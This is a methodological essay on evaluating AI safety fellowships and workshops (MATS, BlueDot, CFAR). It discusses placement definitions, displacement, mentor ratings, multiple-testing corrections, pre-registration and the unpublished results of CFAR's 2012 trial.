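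A supervised test without AI would show what people can do alone, which matters if the programme is meant to help them understand the material. But researchers use AI tools at work, so a ban makes the test less like the job. It may also deter some people from taking part, as it did in METR's follow-up study, and the results would then no longer represent everyone who took the programme.

Allowing AI can distort before-and-after comparisons, because scores may rise if participants use a better model for the second test, even if they have learned nothing. A control group tested on the same dates would share this improvement. It is also fairer to give everyone the same model and usage limit, so that scores don't depend on who pays for the best subscription.

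The evaluator can also record what the AI assistant produces on its own and score how much each participant improves on it. In a forecasting test, for example, participants could all see the assistant's probabilities before giving their own. For a work sample, she could give participants an AI-written research plan with several known errors and ask them to find and correct the errors. If AI does more of the routine work, checking its output may become a larger part of a researcher's job, and this task would test that skill directly.

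With enough participants, an evaluator could randomly assign half of each group to work with AI and half without it. A programme might improve the work people do without AI but make little difference when they have it, because the AI already supplies what the programme teaches. If so, the programme may still have taught its participants a lot, but employers who give their staff AI would gain less from it.

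## Counting careers and research output

Most AI safety programmes exist to get people into the field and help them do good work there, so a test of what participants learned covers only part of that purpose. An outsider can also check whether a participant works in AI safety on a given date, how long she took to get her first job, what she has published and whether she has founded an organisation. These measures don't depend on her opinion of the programme, but the results can change a great deal with how each measure is defined.

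### Who counts as placed

To calculate a placement rate, an evaluator has to decide which employers and roles count, on what date, and out of how many people. In the alumni survey that MATS published in 2024, 49% of the 72 respondents were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned). Another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently, so counting them would raise the placement rate among respondents to 78%.

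| Who counts as placed | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, interns and independent researchers | Respondents | 78% |
| Employees and interns | Respondents | 49% |
| Employees, interns and independent researchers | All alumni, with non-respondents as "no" | 36% |
| Employees and interns | All alumni, with non-respondents as "no" | 22% |

Independent researchers are the hardest group to classify, because some are effectively employed, with a year's grant and a weekly meeting with a supervisor, while others are reading papers between job applications. One sensible rule is to count them only if somebody pays them for the work.

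Second fellowships cause a similar problem. In Chris Clay's database of 647 fellows, 72 (11%) did another fellowship afterwards. If the first programme counted that fellowship as a placement, it could report a success before the fellow had found a job. Clay also estimated that about 30 fellows worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Evaluators have to judge each fellow's role as well as the employer, because these companies employ both safety researchers and people who make AI more powerful.

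Clay roughly estimated that 80% of fellows stayed in AI safety, but he had no formal definition of working in it. Weronika Żurek is wary of that number in her review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). She also cites MATS's figure that 80% of alumni from before 2025 "went on to work on AI safety". That wording could include people who have since left, so the share working in the field on any given date might be lower.

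The date of the count and the choice of denominator matter just as much. The 25% that BlueDot advertises is a share of graduates six months after a course. In its study of the 2022 course, 36% of everyone offered a place were working on AI safety about two years after applying. Comparing the two figures can't show whether the courses have improved.

When fellows are compared with rejected applicants, follow-up for both groups should start at the admission decision, since rejected applicants have no completion date. If follow-up for fellows started at the end of a three-month fellowship, fellows would get three extra months to find a job. A usable measure might be the share of all admitted applicants who, eighteen months after the admission decision, are paid for at least 20 hours a week of work mainly intended to reduce risks from advanced AI.

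### Arriving sooner

For participants who would have entered the field later without the programme, its effect is the time it saved. In the same survey, 10% of MATS alumni said the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These answers are guesses, but an evaluator can measure acceleration by comparing how quickly fellows and near-miss applicants find their first jobs.

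An evaluator should not compare average waiting times among only the people who found jobs. Suppose 50 out of 100 rejected applicants find jobs, after eight months on average. The fellowship gets 50 similar people into jobs after seven months, and another 20, who would otherwise have found nothing, after fifteen. The average for those 70 fellows is 9.3 months, so the fellowship appears to slow people down even though it helped all of them.

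It is better to compare the share of each whole group that has entered the field by each date, as in this invented example.

| Months since the admission decision | Fellows in the field | Comparison group in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 20% |
| 12 | 65% | 50% |
| 18 | 75% | 70% |

At eighteen months, the placement rates of the fellows and the comparison group differ by only 5 percentage points. But half of the fellows had entered the field by about eight and a half months, while the comparison group took about twelve months to reach half. If people enter at a steady rate between these dates and then stay, fellows average about 8.6 months of work in the field over the period and the comparison group 6.3. The fellowship has then added about 2.3 months of work per person, most of which the final placement rate doesn't reflect.

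Recent cohorts may not have had eighteen months yet. Their data are still usable if the evaluator works month by month. Let n be the number of people still looking for a job and still in the study at the start of a month, and d the number who find one during it. Then:

share still without a job after month t = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes a participant from a recent cohort only for the period the evaluator has followed her. It assumes that people who are no longer followed have the same prospects as those who still are. This is reasonable when follow-up ends because a cohort started late, but not when people stopped answering because they had given up on the field.

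A three-month fellowship can also delay someone who would otherwise have found a job in the second month, although she may get a better job afterwards.

### BlueDot's 2022 cohort

BlueDot Impact tried to separate the people its course had brought into the field from those it had only helped along. The application form for the 2022 alignment course asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. From these, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 people it offered places were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 it surveyed the alumni, and it also looked through their LinkedIn pages, websites and blog posts. It found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105. (BlueDot gives this as 37% of the cohort, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.)

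BlueDot then checked what the additional 105 people had written about their plans in 2022. Of these, 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety, while 20 had other plans or none. BlueDot credited the course with bringing the 20 into the field and helping the 85 enter it sooner.

BlueDot deserves credit for using plans recorded at the time and for not claiming all 105. But its method assumes that all 85 people who wanted to enter the field would have done so without the course, and that none of the other 20 would have. Neither is likely. The 20 were interested enough in AI alignment to apply for a course on it, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew many more people to the subject. BlueDot first says that *most* of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, then claims all 20 in its conclusion. Some of the 85 would probably not have entered the field without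 the course, because many people who plan to change careers never do, and applicants may have exaggerated their interest to get a place.

The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. The cost per additional person in the field depends heavily on the net effect of these errors.

| Assumption | Additional people | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of the 20 would have entered anyway | 12 | about £12,500 |
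| BlueDot's estimate | 20 | about £7,500 |
| 8 of the 20 would have entered anyway, but a fifth of the 85 would have given up | 29 | about £5,200 |

BlueDot could have checked its estimate against the 108 applicants it rejected, who had filled in the same form. If many of those with no plans to work in AI safety were doing so by 2024, the course would deserve less credit for its 20. If few of those who wanted to enter the field had done so, the course probably did more for the 85 than speed up their entry, although the rejected applicants were presumably weaker candidates. The difference between the two groups' placement rates would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the comparison could reveal a large error in the estimate but could not confirm an effect of 6 points.

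BlueDot did not estimate how much time the 85 people had saved. If each saved six months, they gained about 42 years of work in total. The 20 new people would contribute 100 years if each stayed for five, or 60 if each stayed for three. Acceleration could therefore be a large part of the course's value, particularly for someone who thinks only the next few years matter.

### How much the field gains

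Even a correct count of additional entrants can overstate how much the field grows. Suppose a programme places 80 alumni in jobs in the field, and 50 of them would have found such jobs anyway, so the programme brings in 30 more people. If 20 of those 30 took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled, the field gains only 10 people. If the programme cost £400,000, that is £5,000 per placement but £40,000 per person added to the field.

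The figure of 10 is right only if the 20 people who lost out either leave the field or push somebody else out of it. If five of them took posts that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains 15 people. The alumni may also be somewhat better than the people they displaced. If the 20 alumni who displaced someone are each 10% more productive than that person would have been, the field gains the equivalent of two more people.

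Thomas-Walters's question for employers is best asked before they make an offer, because they have no choice to justify yet. A hiring manager could record who else is on the shortlist, how good the second choice is, and whether she would otherwise hire that person or leave the post empty. A commenter on the audit suggested checking employers' records to see whether an equally qualified candidate was available at the time and whether similar posts used to stay open longer.

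A hiring manager's answers can be misleading if her second choice attended the same programme. She would truthfully say she had an equally good alternative, even though she might have had neither candidate without the programme. An evaluator should therefore ask about the best candidate who had not attended it.

Alumni who found organisations can create jobs instead of filling existing ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports MATS's claim that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. An evaluator counting these organisations needs a minimum standard, such as two paid staff and a year of operation. She also needs to check where the staff and money came from, because an organisation that hires five researchers away from similar work has not added five researchers to the field.

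### Are people or jobs scarce?

Displacement will be high if good candidates outnumber jobs and low if jobs stay empty. Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Żurek's view that there are plenty of junior researchers but not senior ones. People MATS interviewed at the end of 2025 said the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise juniors. Organisations therefore hired only people who needed little supervision. Some large organisations had room to grow but couldn't get approval for more posts.

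Advertised jobs fit this account. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations. About four of these (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and a further 46% had an explicitly senior title. Those four jobs can't be compared directly with the 2,000 or more fellows whom Żurek expects to finish in 2026, because the count covers one day, leaves out frontier AI companies, and misses unadvertised jobs.

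An employer with many applicants may still have few good alternatives. Żurek reports anecdotal evidence that many operations and field-building jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's standard. Training someone to do such a job well would displace few people. Adding another junior researcher may displace someone even where there is money for both, because the new recruit takes up a supervisor's time. All this evidence is thin. The MATS interviews summarise impressions from organisations that MATS chose, and neither Żurek nor MATS measured how often a hire displaced an equally good candidate.

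### Screening as a benefit

Employers may benefit from a programme even if it changes nobody's chances of entering the field. Checking applicants takes time, and a bad hire takes up scarce supervision. The employers MATS interviewed relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. A fellowship gives a mentor three months to watch someone work. Some employers wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

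On this argument, part of the apparent selection effect is a service to employers, because the programme finds people who would have done well anyway. This service is valuable only if the programme's staff learn something that employers could not easily have learned themselves. Some employers told MATS that three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

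An evaluator could measure the benefit of a fellowship's screening by comparing people hired through the fellowship with people the same employers hired in other ways, recording how many hours of staff time each hire took and whether the person was still there a year later. A supervisor who didn't know how each person was recruited could also rate their work, although that would be hard to arrange in a small organisation. The evaluator should then subtract the time the fellowship's mentors and staff spent on selection, because screening saves the field no time if it takes more of senior researchers' time than employers would have spent.

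### Papers and the time to write them

Publications are more informative about someone's work than a job title, but they take time. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, on the unsigned website of MATS analyses, counts alumni papers. Of the 75 fellows whose latest cohort was the sixth, 57 (76%) had published something, compared with 12 of the 87 (14%) in the ninth cohort. According to the analysis, the ninth cohort had had about six months to publish, and the sixth about two years. Counting what each fellow had published within, say, eighteen months of the admission decision would make the cohorts comparable.

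The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a publication. In the alumni survey, 68% of MATS respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, but the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. Some of these posts may be more useful than many conference papers, though posting one requires nobody's approval. Fellows also work on a research project during the programme, so they are likely to have something to publish at the end. If the question is whether the fellowship made them better researchers, the fairest comparison with rejected applicants counts only work begun after the programme.

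### Ratings by mentors

Counting papers doesn't show how good they are, so programmes also ask for expert judgement. MATS mentors rate fellows on their knowledge of their research area, how well they carry out research, their knowledge of AI safety, and their commitment to its aims. Another unsigned analysis, *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, combined these ratings into the single score that best captured the differences between fellows. In four cohorts of 76 to 106 people, that score captured 60% to 69% of the variation in the ratings, compared with the roughly 25% expected if the four ratings were unrelated.

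The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which mentors who think highly of a fellow rate her highly on everything. That is plausible, but good researchers may also be better in all four qualities, and the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. MATS could test this by having different people rate different qualities. If a fellow's ratings then agreed much less, the halo effect would be the better explanation. Until then, an evaluator shouldn't treat a rise in one of the four ratings as evidence that this particular quality improved.

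Applications predict mentors' ratings of fellows poorly. According to *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, they explain less than 25% of the variation, but its figures for three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%. Those figures are probably too high, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows. The models for the two later cohorts appear to have used nine features, and in groups this small, nine irrelevant features would seem to explain about 15% of the variation by chance. Correcting for this gives roughly 0%, 23% and 12%, so "less than 25%" is about right.

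Applications may still be useful for choosing fellows, because mentors rated only the people who got in, nearly all of whom had strong applications. Height would similarly be a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players, because short players are rarely selected.

Different measures of quality also correlate only weakly with each other. Reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these grades and mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, and almost no correlation between the grades and later publications. The apparent decline could be chance. Ryan Kidd's idea is to have a panel grade fellows' work at the end of the programme, but the low correlations suggest that those grades might not predict what fellows do later.

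Mentors' ratings also cannot show whether a programme is improving. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, and MATS, in its overview of the analyses, takes this as a sign that quality hardly changed. But mentors may have judged each fellow against others they had recently supervised, in which case the average would stay much the same even as fellows improved.

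### Sixty first impressions

A senior researcher's view of someone can change a good deal over a few years. The ratings of 60 junior researchers that Thomas-Walters cites come from LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), in which an anonymous senior researcher rated how promising each had seemed when they first met, before 2021, and how promising each seemed at the time of writing. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37, so the first impressions were about right on average but often wrong about individuals.

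A change of 1.37 points is large here, because most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. If each set of ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, the correlation between them would be only about 0.35. The true correlation may be even lower, because the researcher guessed the first ratings in retrospect, and people who know how someone turned out can easily misremember having predicted it. The later ratings are also flawed, because they often relied on a web search, which reveals jobs and papers more easily than good judgement.

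Ratings also partly reflect the conditions people work in. Beth Barnes, then running an AI evaluations project, says in the same post that people's performance in work trials seemed to depend heavily on things like how much attention she had given them. A low rating might likewise mean that the mentor was busy. The comparison between fellows and rejected applicants would be fairer if several outside experts marked both groups' later work blind.

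### The outcome nobody can observe

Even perfect ratings of research would not measure progress towards the final aim, which is to make a catastrophe caused by AI less likely. Nobody can observe how much a programme changes that probability. A good outcome might have happened without the programme, and a catastrophe could happen even if the programme reduced the risk.

Evaluators therefore have to rely on earlier outcomes, and experts disagree about which are good. Kidd's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Some researchers think it has made AI safer, and others think it has done more harm than good. One of the MATS alumni said that the fellowship had probably moved them into technical research, but that they were less than 70% sure this was good.

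An evaluator can't resolve these disagreements but can report what kind of work the additional people do, so that funders can apply their own views. Suppose one programme adds ten people to the field, six working on interpretability and four on training methods like this one, while another adds eight, all in interpretability. A funder who values both kinds of work equally will prefer the first programme. A funder who thinks the training methods do no good will compare six people with eight and prefer the second.

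## Fixing the analysis in advance

The alumni survey MATS published in 2024 gives a placement rate anywhere from 22% to 78%, depending on who counts as placed and how many people are in the denominator. Even an honest evaluator can easily find an effect that isn't there if she chooses a definition after seeing the results.

Suppose a fellowship with no effect admits 120 applicants by lottery and rejects 120. Eighteen months later, the evaluator finds no significant difference in full-time work on AI safety. She then remembers that five fellows left in the first week, and it seems fair to exclude them. She thinks part-time work should probably count too. A colleague suggests that the fellowship mainly helps career changers, so she also analyses them separately. With two outcomes, two exclusion rules and three groups (everyone, career changers and recent graduates), she has twelve possible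 analyses and a good reason for each. If the first had shown a benefit, she would have stopped there. Researchers call it p-hacking when an evaluator tries analyses until one shows a benefit, even if she doesn't mean to mislead anyone. The name comes from the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

### CFAR's 24 outcomes

Even a careful researcher faces many such choices. In CFAR's 2015 before-and-after study, Keys asked participants how efficiently they had worked the previous day, and for how much of that time they had felt like doing the task at hand. The p-value was 0.06 for the rise in efficiency, just short of significance, 0.02 for the rise in motivation, and 0.01 for the average of the two measures. Anyone who wanted a single figure for the quality of people's working time could have justified any of these,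 but Keys reported all three. He also left out a participant who claimed more than 24 hours of work in a day, and two who reported more motivated hours than working hours. These exclusions were sensible, but he decided on them when he already had the participants' answers.

His summary table contains 24 outcomes. If none of them had truly changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

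1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

By chance alone, an average of 1.2 outcomes would reach significance, half of them for the worse. Keys found 13 significant changes, all improvements, which is far more than chance would produce in independent tests. Chance could still account for a few of them. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0021 here. Five effects meet this stricter threshold: satisfaction with work, conscientiousness, the rate of acquiring useful techniques, emotions that help rather than hinder, and effective approaches to projects.

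Happiness just misses the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0023. It passes under Holm's method, which gives the same protection against false positives but is slightly less strict. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23, and so on until one fails. Happiness comes sixth, where the threshold is 0.0026.

The tests were not independent, because happier people also tend to be more satisfied with their lives and to feel less stuck. If the 24 outcomes amounted to eight separate ones, each measured three times, the chance of at least one false positive would fall from 71% to 34%. But each false positive would then come with two others, so many significant results are weaker evidence when the outcomes overlap. The Bonferroni correction still works for overlapping outcomes, though it is stricter than it needs to be.

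The correction deals only with chance, so passing it does not show that an effect is causal. If participants signed up at a low point, or learned at the workshop which answers sound best, the p-values could be very small even if the workshop changed nothing else.

Keys deserves credit for reporting every outcome measure that stayed in the survey, including 11 that showed no significant change, because many researchers leave some out. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, cite a check of social-science experiments whose questionnaires were on file, which found that about 70% of the studies did not report all their outcomes.

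CFAR removed seven questions and added one while the study was running, and Keys did not report the answers to any of these eight. CFAR dropped six of the seven in June 2014 to shorten the survey, before any participant had reached the follow-up, so the results can't have influenced that decision.

A bigger problem is that Keys built his overall improvement score mainly from the measures that had risen significantly, so its average of 0.54 standard deviations was bound to be positive. The score is still useful for comparing early respondents with late ones, but it exaggerates the typical change across everything he measured.

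### Registrations, plans and registered reports

When CFAR posted the study on LessWrong, a commenter asked it to publish in advance next time what data it planned to collect and how it would analyse them. This seemed easy and would reassure sceptics that CFAR had not changed its analysis afterwards. More than ten years later, none of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had specified its outcome measures before a cohort ran.

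Pre-registration means posting a public, time-stamped statement of the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before seeing the data. Psychologists expect a registration to include the analysis, but the American Economic Association's registry requires only brief details. A full pre-analysis plan specifies the outcome variables, exclusions and statistical model precisely enough for someone else to run the analysis. With a registered report, before any results exist, a journal reviews the question and methods and agrees to publish the study if the researchers do what they proposed.

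The best-known evidence for registration comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, but only 2 of the 25 published later did. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so investigators free to choose the main outcome afterwards could have claimed many more successes.

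Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't show that registration caused the change, partly because ordinary heart care was also improving. Another reason for doubt is that the registry opened in February 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had first received funding before that year. Their investigators probably registered after the trials had begun, though possibly before seeing any results.

Registration also achieves little if investigators can revise it later. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that investigators in many trials changed the main outcome after the start or completion date, and that these trials were more likely to report a significant result.

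In economics, the detail of the plan seems to matter more than registration itself. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials and looked for an excess of results just past the 5% significance threshold, which suggests selective reporting. Registered trials had about the same excess as unregistered ones. Among the 83 registered trials, however, the share of just-significant results was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a full plan than in those without. About a third of the estimates in registered trials used unregistered outcomes, and some registrations were as vague as "health outcomes".

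This is only moderate support for full plans. Trials with a plan did not do significantly better than trials with no registration, so the researchers who registered without a plan may have differed from the others. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance and call it exploratory.

The evidence from psychology is less encouraging. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar ones that were not. The pre-registered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects, though more of them included a power calculation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) says that pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but the evidence it cites includes the van den Akker study, which found neither.

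Registered reports show the largest difference. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was confirmed in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose this format for hypotheses they doubt, which would explain some of the gap. But we would also expect a gap if authors stop reporting results selectively once publication no longer depends on them.

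Few bootcamp evaluations will go to a journal, but a funder could fill the journal's role by approving the design and promising to publish whatever the results. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) points out that reviewers can judge a study without seeing its results even if it isn't registered. It also argues that open data would provide much of the same benefit, since readers could run unreported analyses themselves. That is a fair point about laboratory experiments, but training programmes hold private information about named people, and a public plan matters more when readers can't check the data. CFAR, for example, had promised its participants privacy, so it planned to share the data only with a few statisticians who would protect it.

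### Records that already exist

Pre-registration is harder to rely on when a study uses old application records. The cheapest study of a fellowship would compare the careers of people it has already admitted with those of applicants who narrowly missed out, but the organiser could have looked at the data before registering anything. *Screening p-Hackers* (2021) considers pre-registration inapplicable to existing datasets for this reason. A commenter on the audit, who works in global health, pointed out that a programme could easily give an AI model its applicant data and a description of the design, run the study privately, and share the data only if it liked the answer. The programme could also rig the result by making small changes to the records before handing them over.

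A time stamp shows when somebody posted a plan, but it can't show what they already knew. Brodeur and colleagues wrote their plan after collecting the test statistics. They disclosed this, and described their whole study as exploratory because they couldn't prove that they hadn't analysed the data first. A fellowship should do the same, and also list anything its staff already know about how applicants fared.

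Using an outside analyst makes it less likely that a private look at the data will affect the results. She should receive every application, including the rejected ones, before anyone collects outcomes. She should then look up the applicants' careers herself, so that staff can't leave out unfavourable cases. Publishing the analysis plan also gives her a reason to refuse if the programme later asks for a more favourable analysis.

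The coders who classify the careers should not know who was admitted. Suppose 15% of each group is hard to classify, such as PhD students with a single paper on AI safety. If a coder who likes the fellowship counts 70% of the borderline fellows as working in the field but only 30% of the borderline rejected applicants, her bias alone creates a difference of 6 percentage points between the groups. Hiding who was admitted takes some work, because fellows usually list the fellowship on LinkedIn. An assistant could copy each person's job on the relevant date and delete any mention of the programme before the coders see it.

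It is also better for several programmes to commit to the evaluation before any of them sees its results. If 17 programmes had no effect and each ran its own study, there would be a 35% chance that at least one found a significant benefit. A programme that found one would be keen to publish, and the others might not publish at all. If they all sign up first and the analyst publishes the list, everybody can see who withdraws.

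None of this fully rules out someone looking at the outcomes before writing the plan. The surest protection is to study outcomes that don't exist yet. For example, people who received a decision in April 2026 will reach the eighteen-month mark in October 2027. A programme could post its analysis plan for them now and use its older records only to refine the method.

### A one-page plan

This plan is for an invented fellowship with 120 places per cohort. The fellowship admits its strongest applicants as usual and fills the remaining places by lottery.

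| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does winning a place raise the chance of working in AI safety? |
| Population | Everyone in the lotteries for the next three cohorts. In each cohort, staff admit the 40 highest scorers and draw lots among the next 160 for the other 80 places. This gives 240 winners and 240 losers. |
| Primary outcome | Paid work for at least 20 hours a week, mainly intended to reduce risks from advanced AI. Independent researchers count if somebody pays them. Fellowships and courses do not count. |
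| Date | Eighteen months after the admission decision. |
| Coding | Two coders who don't know who won classify each person separately. A third settles disagreements. |
| Model | The share of winners in the field minus the share of losers, compared within each cohort and adjusted for application score. Winners who don't attend still count as winners, and nobody is excluded. |
| Missing data | The analyst emails anyone the coders can't find and offers $50 for a reply. People who remain missing count as not in the field. She also reports worst-case bounds. |
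| Smallest effect that matters | 10 percentage points. At £15,000 per place, a smaller effect would mean paying over £150,000 for each additional person in the field. |
| Decision rule | Large enough if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 10 points, too small if all of it is below 10, and otherwise inconclusive. |
| Exploratory analyses | Months until the first job; separate results for career changers. |

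Writing the plan before paying for the study shows what the study can settle. With 240 people in each group, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Under the decision rule, an observed effect of 20 points would be large enough and an effect of zero would be too small. An effect of 12 points would be statistically significant but inconclusive, since the interval would run from 3 to 21 points. If that is the most likely result, the fellowship should add cohorts or find partners.

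A programme with only old records and a strict admission score could adapt two lines of the plan. The population would be everyone within a stated distance of the cutoff, and the model would be a regression discontinuity, with one line fitted on each side of the cutoff. The programme also has to choose the distance in advance, because trying several would again give it many analyses to choose from.

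Somebody also has to compare the finished report with the plan. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for making such comparisons between registrations and papers.

### Room to learn

Young programmes change constantly, and their staff may fear that a fixed analysis would stop them from noticing anything unexpected. One commenter on the audit thought that programmes at this stage shouldn't bother to measure whether they work, and should instead choose a short-term measure of performance, hire a talented manager with an incentive to improve it, and keep adjusting the programme. That may be a good way to run a bootcamp, but a manager whose reward depends on a number can also raise it by counting more generously, so it is even more important to define the measure in advance.

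A plan restricts only the confirmatory analysis, which tests a claim made in advance. Staff can look freely for unexpected patterns as long as they label this work exploratory. Suppose they check twenty subgroups and find that fellows with policy backgrounds did unusually well. If recruiting more of them costs little, the programme might reasonably try it. It shouldn't advertise the finding until it has tested that one prediction on the next cohort. A fluke would have only a 2.5% chance of reappearing as a significant benefit.

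Brodeur and colleagues say that problems such as high dropout and low take-up may force researchers to change their analysis. A programme can depart from its plan if it explains why and, where possible, also reports the planned result. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a proposal by Banerjee and colleagues that researchers publish a short report with the results of the planned analysis, alongside a longer paper that can depart from the plan. This would suit a fellowship, because its funders might read the short report and its staff would learn more from the longer paper.

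Full pre-analysis plans in economics can take a long time to write, which is hardest on researchers with few resources. A fellowship evaluation with one main outcome and one comparison has much less to specify.

CFAR came close to separating exploration from confirmation. Its earlier studies had given Keys reason to expect changes in three of the 24 outcomes: general self-efficacy, emotional stability and growth mindset. If CFAR had published those predictions beforehand, readers would have needed to correct for only three tests, with a threshold of 0.017. Emotional stability, with a p-value of 0.008, would have passed, while self-efficacy (0.049) and growth mindset (0.43) would have failed. Because CFAR didn't publish them, a sceptical reader has to correct for all 24 outcomes, and emotional stability fails too.

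## Results published late or not at all

An analysis plan doesn't help readers who never see the results. An organisation can mislead people with accurate numbers if it publishes its good results and withholds the disappointing ones. Researchers call this publication bias. Time-lag bias is the milder version, in which all the results are eventually published but the good ones appear first.

### Reasons to wait

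Some delays have nothing to do with the result. A one-year follow-up can't be reported until at least a year after the workshop. In a waiting-list trial, the evaluator should withhold the results until everyone on the list has answered the last survey, because people who hear that the workshop had no effect may give up their places or answer differently.

A programme may also wait to combine several small groups before analysing them. Some time after 2017, CFAR said it was still collecting measures like those in its 2015 study, but analysed them in large batches because one workshop was too small to distinguish an effect from chance. That is a good reason to wait if the programme sets the batch size beforehand, since otherwise it can stop collecting data when the average looks good. CFAR said only that it was working on a couple of years' data.

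Privacy is a reason to withhold individual answers, but rarely averages. When readers asked for the raw data from the 2015 study, one suggested replacing incomes with ranks, and another suggested asking participants whether they were willing to release their answers. A third objected that researchers have often identified people in supposedly anonymous data. He would consider even an anonymised release a mild breach of confidence unless CFAR had warned him of it when he gave his answers. His concern was reasonable, but a table of each group's average, standard deviation and size would reveal almost nothing about any individual.

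The most common reason for delay is probably that staff are busy. In the discussion of CFAR's December 2013 fundraising post, a reader asked why CFAR had published one report on its probability experiments and then stopped, and whether he should offer money for the data. CFAR replied that it had run a second experiment but not yet written it up, and had another in preparation. It attributed its silence about the data to "a small team of somewhat overbooked people dropping a thing". That explanation is plausible, but the delay can still do harm, because staff who have time to write up only one of two experiments will usually choose the one with something to announce.

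A simple test is whether the organisation could have named the publication date before it saw the data. It could have if the delay came from a one-year follow-up or a waiting list, but not if it decided whether to write up the study after seeing the results.

### What happened to CFAR's 2012 trial

CFAR's small trial of randomised admissions shows how a result can go missing without anyone deciding to hide it.

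| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2012 | CFAR randomises some admissions and runs the first surveys. |
| September 2013 | CFAR emails participants to begin the one-year follow-up. |
| 28 December 2013 | A fundraising post mentions three outcomes that did not improve and promises the details "soon". |
| Winter 2014–15 | In another fundraiser thread, a CFAR representative says the results are still unpublished. |
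| 12 December 2015 | CFAR posts its before-and-after study, which mentions two outcomes from 2012 that did improve. It again promises the full results soon. |
| 2018 or later | An outside assessment describes the trial as "either unpublished or unfindable". |

The winter thread began when a critic quoted CFAR's claim on its website that it was "breaking new ground" by using randomised trials to study the long-term effects of rationality training. He pointed out that CFAR had published no papers on these trials and advised people not to donate until it did. Another reader thought two or three years was a reasonable wait for a study of long-term effects. CFAR's representative conceded that the website was out of date and that CFAR should not be making the claim. When asked whether CFAR might publish a write-up, she said it would be good to do and that she was "a bit embarrassed" that it hadn't.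 She also expected CFAR to randomise some admissions in 2015 and to have the results in 2016.

In December 2015, somebody who had been in the control group complained in a comment on the new study that CFAR had never reported the earlier data. They wrote that this was disappointing and made them trust the new data less. CFAR agreed that not posting the results had been a mistake. It explained that the trial had been underpowered and that it hadn't thought the results very informative.

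There is no trace of the full results, or of any results from the surveys of participants' friends or from randomised admissions in 2015. CFAR's December 2015 list of surveys mentions no random assignment after 2012.

CFAR mentioned the three disappointing outcomes first, while asking for money, and the two improvements came out two years later. Time-lag bias would predict the opposite order, so it would be unfair to accuse CFAR of hiding bad news.

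Readers can't interpret the two improvements, both significant at the 1% level, because they don't know how many outcomes CFAR tested. If the workshops had no effect, chance would produce an average of 0.1 results that strong among ten outcomes and one among a hundred, so two would be remarkable in the first case and unsurprising in the second. CFAR said in 2013 only that the details would include many more negative results. Readers could have judged which case was closer to the truth from a bare list of the outcomes.

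People can also come to believe that an unpublished trial showed things it never tested. *On an RCT for ESPR*, the outside assessment, considers how to evaluate a European summer programme on rationality for students, which CFAR instructors helped to teach. Its author had heard that some of the instructors strongly believed in-person teaching was much more effective, based on their experience and "perhaps" on the 2012 trial. That trial compared people who won a place at a workshop with people who didn't, so it could not have shown whether a workshop is better than recorded classes or an online course. Anyone who could read a description of the trial would have seen this.

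### Why a small trial is still worth publishing

CFAR was right that its trial was underpowered, but this is a poor reason to withhold results, because small trials can be pooled. Averaging k trials of equal size divides the standard error by √k. A trial the size of CFAR's, with groups of 15 and 17, has a standard error of about 0.35 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.11, which eleven such trials would achieve if they measured the same thing in similar programmes.

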